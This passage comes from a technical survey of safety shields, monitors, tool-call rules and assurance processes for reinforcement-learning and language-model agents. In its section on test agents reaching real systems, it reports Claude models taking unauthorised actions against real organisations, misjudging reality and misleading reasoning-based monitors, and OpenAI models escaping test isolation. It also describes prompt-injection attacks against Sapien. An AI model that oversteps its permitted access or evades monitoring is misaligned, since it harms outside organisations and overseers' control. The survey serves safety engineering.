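*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy alongside the task policy. The backup policy ignores the reward and only minimises the chance of a violation. Before each action, the shield estimates the chance of a violation if the robot takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. If the estimate is below the limit for that step, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

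The step limits must add up to no more than the total permitted risk ε. For an episode of 100 steps and ε = 5 per cent, each limit could be 0.05 per cent. Goodall and Belardinelli note that dividing the risk evenly is usually too cautious. They also describe a running budget from which the shield subtracts only each step's immediate risk.

According to their theorem, the total risk stays within ε, but the printed conditions don't ensure this because they omit the backup policy's risk. Suppose the first step has an unavoidable risk of 4 per cent. The shield gives this step to the backup policy, and the task policy can then add almost 0.05 per cent at each of the other 99 steps, bringing the total to about 8.6 per cent. The conditions guarantee a total of at most 2ε in general, and ε if the backup policy can complete the episode without risk.

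How much the shield protects during training depends on what the team knows about the transition probabilities. If the team knows them exactly, the step limits hold from the first training episode. If the shield estimates them from experience, the limits hold with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. A third version of the shield learns the chance of a violation directly, without a model, and becomes correct only in the long run.

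Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact version with ProbShield, which also divides a risk budget among the possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
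| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Each method falls slightly short of the required safety on one task, but the shortfalls are small enough that they could be due to chance. RECREG earns more reward on all four tasks, although ProbShield can in theory permit better policies. ProbShield's policy has to learn budgets as well as actions, which is evidently hard enough to cancel this theoretical advantage.

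For tasks with camera images, RECREG uses a neural network that predicts what will happen next. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield reduced the violation rate from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000 without lowering the return. But these experiments allowed a 1 per cent risk at each step of episodes lasting up to 27,000 steps, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

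### Shielding during training or afterwards

A shield that is active during training prevents accidents while the policy explores. According to the survey, it often also reduces the number of samples needed, because the agent spends more time in safe states.

The learning algorithm has to account for the shield's interventions. If the shield replaces "go" with "wait", the algorithm should credit the resulting reward to "wait". A policy can also get stuck proposing actions that are well rewarded but always blocked. Goodall and Belardinelli prevent this by giving every blocked action a value of zero during training. Their proof assumes that rewards are never negative, because with negative rewards a value of zero could make a blocked action look better than a safe one.

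A shield added after training works with any finished policy, including one from a vendor. However, the policy has not learned what to do when the shield intervenes. At the junction, it might repeatedly propose going immediately while the fallback keeps it waiting. A policy trained with a shield has never experienced the results of the blocked actions, so it may be unsafe if somebody later removes the shield to save computing time. In both cases, reliability tests should run the policy and the shield together.

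### Monitors that predict a violation

A monitor does not need a model of the environment. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicts safety violations from a policy's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward for each action. It divides each Q-value by a chosen number, rounds the result up, and treats states with the same results as one. With a divisor of 10, a state with Q-values of 42 and 17 is grouped with a state with Q-values of 48 and 12, because both pairs become 5 and 2. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns from labelled test episodes which grouped states tend to occur in unsafe episodes. During operation, it estimates the probability of a violation at every step, with a confidence interval.

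Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on three standard control problems. About halfway through the episode, it predicted violations accurately with a low rate of false alarms. The operator can trigger the alarm when the upper end of the confidence interval crosses a threshold or wait until the lower end does. Using the upper end gives an earlier warning but more false alarms.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance if failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails in one episode in 1,000, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of the failures but also raises an alarm in 2 per cent of safe episodes. Then only about one alarm in 22 is genuine. This may be acceptable if the response is to slow down, but people who have to take over each time may start to ignore the alarms.

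SMARLA issues a warning but does not determine the response. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest handing control to a human driver or braking automatically. A handover helps only if the warning leaves the driver enough time to understand the situation.

A monitor based on Q-values depends on the policy's own estimates. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed high until shortly before it lost its ring of stones, and a similar error in a robot's Q-values could hide danger from the monitor. SMARLA also works only with policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, make no random choices and have Q-values that the monitor can read.

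Another type of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. It might measure how far the current camera image is from the nearest training image, after a network has reduced both to a short list of numbers. Developers can set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of ordinary images exceed it. At ten images a second, that would still cause a false alarm every ten seconds on average, so the monitor should wait for several unfamiliar images in a row before raising an alarm. The method can detect snow on a ramp that the robot has only seen dry, but it can also react to harmless changes and miss dangers in familiar scenes.

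### Rules for tool calls

A language-model agent rarely has an MDP from which to calculate risks, but its actions pass through a program that can check them. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine that compares each tool call with rules written for the user's current request. A separate language model writes the rules before the agent starts. This model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so malicious instructions in an email or a web page cannot influence it.

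The rules can depend on what the agent has already done and read. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", they could require the agent to read the list of invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay the amount on the invoice. A simple list of permitted tools would allow a payment of any amount to anyone. When Sapien blocks a call, it returns the broken rule to the agent so the agent can try again.

Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my to-do list", leave the details to a document. The engine at first permits the agent only to read the list, and writes further rules once the agent has read it. When ordinary code can't check a condition, such as whether an email summarises a document faithfully, the engine sends a language model a narrow yes-or-no question.

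Tiffany and colleagues tested security by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely, then checking whether the rules permit any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. This is a stricter test than counting how often an agent falls for a prompt injection. Of the two benchmarks, AgentDojo has short tasks and Toolathlon has longer ones. The Toolathlon results in the table are for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the AgentDojo ranges cover four models.

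| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by a list of permitted tools | Blocked by Sapien | Effect of Sapien on task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 949 | 83–87% | 93–95% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks completed |
| Toolathlon | 212 | 32% | 65% | Within 4% of the agent without rules |

On a subset of 20 Toolathlon tasks, Sapien blocked between 62.5 and 85 per cent of attacks, depending on the model. Most of the attacks it did not block worked through the content of a permitted action, such as a false statement in a report the user had requested. These percentages are shares of a fixed list of attacks. An attacker who can choose a goal will choose one that the rules permit, so the percentages are not estimates of how often Sapien would block such an attacker.

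The protection also requires narrow tools. A rule can limit the recipient and amount of a payment, but it can't easily determine what an arbitrary Python program will do. For this reason, none of the agents in the Toolathlon tests had the tool for running Python code.

### Costs and new weaknesses

Shields can greatly reduce performance. Goodall and Belardinelli measured this on three simulated driving tasks with camera images.

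| Task | Return without a shield | Return with RECREG | Violation rate without a shield | Violation rate with RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 22.2 | 17.3 | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6 | 7.9 | 18.8% | 2.1% |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 8.4% | 0.4% |

The shield reduced the return by 22 per cent on the first task and by about 60 per cent on the other two. If the violation rates are per step, which seems likely given their size, the shielded robot still breaks the rule about five times in a PointGoal1 episode of 1,000 steps. Whether the shield is worth the lower return depends on how much damage a violation does.

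The calculations also take time. RECREG's image-based version simulates 512 possible futures of 30 steps each before every action, and training with the shield takes about twice as long as without it. Sapien's ordinary checks take less than a millisecond, but writing the rules takes much longer. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On the short AgentDojo tasks, writing the rules took about two thirds of the total time.

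A shield can also share the policy's mistakes. If both rely on the same camera, glare that hides the edge of the ramp will affect both. A separate sensor, such as a switch that detects when a wheel leaves the ground, protects against this better than more complex processing of the same image.

Attackers may target the shield itself. The 2018 design stores the chance of a violation for each action in a table, so operators can change the threshold while the system runs. Someone with write access to the threshold could disable the shield without touching the policy. The owner therefore needs to protect the shield's model, table and threshold as carefully as the policy file, and ensure that no action can bypass the check. Sapien's guarantee likewise holds only if every tool call passes through the engine.

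An attacker may also want the system to stop. A trolley left at the junction could make every action exceed the limit and keep the robot waiting all day. Sapien does not prevent such attacks either, since an injected instruction that makes an agent give up produces no forbidden tool call. For a parcel robot, stopping usually only delays a delivery, but a drone in the air needs a fallback that includes somewhere to land.

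## Building the requirements into the development process

Shields, tests and proofs cover only the conditions that someone wrote down, and their results hold only until the policy or its environment changes. A development process determines who writes and checks those conditions, and when they need rechecking.

### The AIDL life cycle

Wirsing and Belzner's process, AIDL, consists of two loops. In the development loop, a team writes requirements, models the environment, trains a policy and verifies it. In the operations loop, the running system monitors itself and its surroundings, works out what situation it is in, and adapts. Deployment leads from development to operation, and data from operation can start a new round of development. The team doesn't use the simulator in the requirements phase, because that is when it specifies what the simulator must contain.

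In the table, italics mark what Wirsing and Belzner specify or adopt from EDLC, the more general life cycle of the ASCENS project. The other entries come from other research.

| Phase | Reliability | Robustness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | *Minimum probability and confidence for each safety goal* | *Adaptation domain* | Attacker's powers and budget |
| Modelling and training | *Constrained MDP; shielding or safe exploration if training itself must be safe* | *Several possible MDPs; meta-learning or online planning*; robust planning, domain randomisation | Training against adversaries; records of who changed the data, simulator or reward |
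| Verification | *Statistical or Bayesian model checking*; confidence sequences | *Validation in the real environment*; reachability analysis | *Automated checks of security properties*; newly trained adversaries, search for triggers |
| Deployment | *Choice of infrastructure*; tests of policy and shield together | *Choice of the real environment*; comparison of simulator and site | Fingerprint of the policy file, limited access |
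| Monitoring | *Data on the system's behaviour*; prediction of violations | *Checks of the MDP's assumptions; detection of drift and anomalies* | Rules for tool calls, query limits |
| Feedback | *Data for redesign and renewed verification* | *New development cycle if the environment changes* | New attacks, added to the attacker model |

The adaptation domain can be a set of MDPs or a probability distribution over them. The team's choice between the two in the requirements phase determines whether the later evidence can support a worst-case guarantee or only a statement about most environments. Most of the security column is an addition to the paper, where security appears only as one of the properties that EDLC's verification methods can check.

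Adaptation during operation can undermine verification. Wirsing and Belzner distinguish weak adaptation, such as changing a control parameter, from strong adaptation, such as updating the transition probabilities or exchanging a sensor function. After strong adaptation, the running system may no longer be the one the team verified. Verifying the system in simulation while it runs could catch this, but Wirsing and Belzner leave that to future research. Until then, a team needs its own list of adaptations that require a new round of development.

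### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS-RL, the method they demonstrated on the delivery vehicle, from AMLAS, a method for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. AMLAS-RL has six stages:

1. **Safety scoping.** The team describes the component, the system and the operating environment, and assigns safety requirements to the component.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these requirements into terms that developers can use. The delivery vehicle's policy controls all its movements, so its requirements needed no translation. The team did mark the limits on collisions and unsafe zones as working against the aim of reaching the goal.
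3. **Data management.** The team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.
4. **Model learning.** The developers design the reward, train one or more policies, choose the best by the internal tests and log their decisions.
5. **Verification.** A separate team tests the chosen policy according to its own plan.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy inside the complete system. A vehicle might have learned always to drive in reverse, for example, which could damage the goods even if it met all three requirements.

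The third stage differs most from AMLAS, which produces datasets at this point and checks whether they are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, so Imrie and colleagues apply these four properties to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator's inputs should resemble those of the deployed system, its dynamics should match the real ones, and it should cover the whole operating environment. The training plan should make the agent explore widely and revisit states where necessary.

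The vehicle example avoids the hardest of these checks because the vehicle exists only in the simulator. Imrie and colleagues write that the simulator can capture the vehicle's dynamics and surroundings perfectly. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

### Separate developers and verifiers

The developers do not see the verification plan while they build the policy, so they cannot tune the policy to pass its tests. This separation was useful for the vehicle because only the verification team ran targeted tests close to the obstacle, where the vehicle missed two of its three requirements.

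A hidden test works only once, because afterwards the developers know which starting positions caused trouble. The verification team therefore needs new targeted tests for the next version. It also needs to count attempts, since each new version has another chance to pass by luck.

Separate teams can also share a mistake. Both of the vehicle's teams used the same simulator, so an error in its model of friction would have affected both sets of results.

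### The assurance case

Each stage of AMLAS-RL ends with an argument. The team takes a standard pattern and fills in its own claims and evidence, and these arguments go into an assurance case for the whole system. Imrie and colleagues do not print the argument for their vehicle, but part of one might claim that the vehicle collides on at most 10 per cent of missions at a particular site. That claim depends on four others:

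- The policy stays within the limit in the simulator.
- The simulator reproduces the site closely enough.
- The policy on the vehicle is the one that the team tested.
- Somebody will notice if the site changes.

The published trials support only the first of these. Writing out the argument shows what evidence is missing, which a test report with a low collision rate does not. An assurance case can still be persuasive and wrong, so reviewers need the records behind each figure. For example, Imrie and colleagues report a collision rate of 7.56 per cent for the developers' 1,000 trials, but that would be 75.6 collisions. The error hardly affects the verdict, but a reviewer with the test log could quickly correct it.

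Imrie and colleagues contrast their method with a safety case for a physical model car, whose makers applied three AMLAS stages to an existing component. Starting earlier makes it easier to fix any gap the argument reveals, because the team can still change the requirements or the training plan.

### A plan for the delivery vehicle

The table shows how a team could record the vehicle's requirements. The owners, the security requirement and the probability of 0.95 are examples. Each test uses 1,000 trials, a number fixed in advance. The limits give 98 per cent confidence by the Clopper–Pearson method.

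| Requirement | Owner | Evidence | Acceptance limit | Event that forces a new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left, with probability at least 0.6 | Fleet operator | Trials with random placement | At least 633 successes | Any retraining |
| Spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones, with probability at least 0.95 | Owner of the goods | The same trials | At most 35 missions over 20 steps | More sensitive goods, or zones that move |
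| Collide with probability at most 0.1 | Head of the recovery crew | The same trials | At most 80 collisions | New kinds of obstacle |
| Reach the goal with probability at least 0.6 from starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle | Site manager | Trials from such starts | At least 633 successes | New layout of the loading area |
| Keep to the collision limit when an attacker can move the obstacle but not alter the software | Security officer | An adversary trained on a stated budget, then trials against it | At most 80 collisions | New attack method, or any retraining |
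| Use no more energy per step than in the tests | Maintenance staff | Battery logs from real missions | No mission above the tested rate | New battery, cold weather or heavier loads |
| Run the policy that passed the tests | Operations staff | Fingerprint of the policy file | Exact match | Every start-up |

The developers' 602 successes would not have been enough. The tests need no Bonferroni correction, because the vehicle has to pass all of them. If it violates one of the statistical requirements, it has at most a 2 per cent chance of passing the test for that requirement, and therefore at most a 2 per cent chance of passing them all. The fourth row covers only the average over starts near the obstacle, so a team that wants a guarantee for every such start has to search for the worst one.

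### What a change does to earlier evidence

The probability that a policy satisfies a requirement depends on the policy, the environment and the sensors that connect them, so changing any of these can change the probability. Retraining changes the policy. Results from an old simulator describe a different environment from the new one, even if the policy is the same. A new camera may produce different pixels from the same scene and lead to a different action, even if the network and site are unchanged.

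Some evidence survives these changes better than the rest:

| Evidence | Retrained policy | New simulator | New sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated test runs | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Failed attacks in simulation | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Proof about the network's single decisions | Repeat | Still holds | Holds for the same readings, which may now mean something else |
| Intervals for transition probabilities, from real data | Still hold | Still hold | Hold if the states keep their meaning |
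| Shield built from those intervals | Still holds, but test it with the new policy | Still holds | Check what the shield observes |

Data about the environment stays useful longer than data about one policy. This is a reason to spend part of the test budget on measuring the site, especially if the team expects to retrain often.

A team testing a new policy can reuse results from the old policy's simulated episodes if the simulator recorded its random numbers. The team feeds the observations from each old episode to the new policy. If the new policy picks the same action at every step, the episode would have run identically, so its result carries over. Otherwise, the team reruns the episode from the first step at which the actions differ, with the same random numbers. If the policies differ in 80 of 1,000 episodes, the team needs only 80 partial reruns instead of 1,000 full ones. This method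 is unsuitable if the developers used those episodes to train or select the new policy, because the test would then favour it.

All of this requires knowing which version each result belongs to. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) sorts methods by whether they help to develop, acquire or maintain a system. It recommends tools that trace results automatically, because collecting evidence by hand is laborious.

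### Test agents that reached real systems

A team can also be wrong about the environment from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one outside partner had built all the tests.

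The error went unnoticed for months. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic first disclosed incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so the January incident came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

The models did not reliably catch the mistake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model shown the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to identify the system as real. Claude Opus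 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

A team also cannot rely on a monitor that reads the agent's explanations. Anthropic later tested such monitors on the records of the Mythos 5 incident and found that they would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. The check has to come from outside the agent. For example, before every run, a program could try to reach an outside address from within the test environment and cancel the run if it succeeds.

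The network needs monitoring throughout the run as well as a check at the start, because an agent may open a connection later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Isolation matters particularly in cybersecurity evaluations because developers commonly switch off a model's cybersecurity safeguards for them, as Anthropic did in the evaluations it investigated.

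Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents, and has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners. But it attributes the incidents only partly to the misconfiguration, and counts the models' recklessness and biased reasoning as alignment failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions. Checking the environment for mistakes would not have prevented them, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

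The delivery vehicle also depends on assumptions that no test of the policy can check. The simulated battery loses one unit of energy per step whatever the vehicle does. Successful missions end with 161 of 250 units left on average, so a slightly higher drain would mainly affect long missions. If the drain were three times as high, the battery would run out even on a mission of average length. Only measurements on a real vehicle can establish the actual drain.

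### Conflicts between requirements

Constraints often reduce the return. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, for example, reduced it by 22 to 60 per cent in simulated driving. However, one of Mason and colleagues' restricted agents achieved a higher return than the unrestricted one. A team should therefore measure a constraint's effect on the return before relaxing it.

Robustness can conflict with average performance when a policy exceeds its success target by only a small margin. To meet its target everywhere, the delivery vehicle would have to gain 2.4 percentage points near the obstacle without losing more than 0.8 points in ordinary trials. Training with more starts near the obstacle might achieve this, but nobody has published the result of such retraining. If it failed, the operator would have to lower the target, permit fewer starting positions or design a better policy.

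Frequent updates limit how much operational evidence can accumulate about each version of a policy. Suppose a fleet completes 1,000 missions a week. If the operator replaces the policy every week, a week without a failure is only enough to conclude, at 98 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.39 per cent. If the same policy runs for a year without a failure, the bound falls to about 0.0075 per cent. An operator who replaces the policy weekly cannot reach that bound from operational data alone, however good each version is.

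Keeping an old version also has risks. In a simulated test Anthropic built to resemble the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Delaying the newer models so that older test results still applied would have kept a worse model in use. But a newer version is not always better in every respect, as the update to Fable 5.1 showed. A sensible compromise is to release urgent fixes immediately and collect the others into less frequent updates, each with a full set of tests.

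### What standards and law require

ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality model for AI systems, lists qualities that teams can compare their requirements against. The current edition dates from 2023, and CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024) adopts it unchanged as a European standard. ISO is preparing a second edition, and voting on the draft closed in March 2026.

The draft, published in Europe as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, lists availability and fault tolerance alongside robustness. Security includes confidentiality, integrity and "intervenability", the degree to which an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm. A team reading this list might notice that its own requirements don't cover stopping the robot. But the definitions only describe each quality as a matter of degree, so the team must choose the degree it needs. ISO/IEC TS 25058, a companion document on measuring these qualities,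 is also under revision, according to ISO.

The EU's AI Act makes some of its ethical principles legally binding for high-risk systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Article 15* covers reliability, robustness and security in some form but contains no numerical limits.

| What Article 15 demands | What developers still have to choose |
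|---|---|
| An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the life cycle | The required probability, confidence and period |
| Levels of accuracy and their metrics in the instructions for use | The metric, which for a policy could be its satisfaction probability |
| Systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | The range of faults and conditions |
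| Resilience to outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities, with measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and adversarial inputs where appropriate | The attacker's powers and budget |

Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" has no end point, since developers can usually gain a little more robustness by accepting a lower return. The instructions must declare levels and metrics only for accuracy, so a buyer who wants robustness figures may have to ask for them in the contract. Article 15 also requires developers to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A policy's actions always influence what it observes next, but this duty applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market.

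These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems covered through the product laws in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, gives late technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

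The same regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component", one of the terms used to decide whether a system is high-risk. A component now counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for automation or convenience do not count. The definition might therefore cover a shield that prevents collisions but not a policy that only plans delivery routes.

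If a delivery vehicle counts as machinery, most of the AI Act's high-risk regime no longer applies to it directly, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules. Neither amendment mentions reinforcement learning or sets a failure rate.

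Manufacturers may also be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through general product-security rules. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces a provision of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act under which a high-risk product that meets that act's security requirements also counts, on certain conditions, as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Manufacturers would still need evidence that the policy meets the separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, for example that it copes with a wet ramp.
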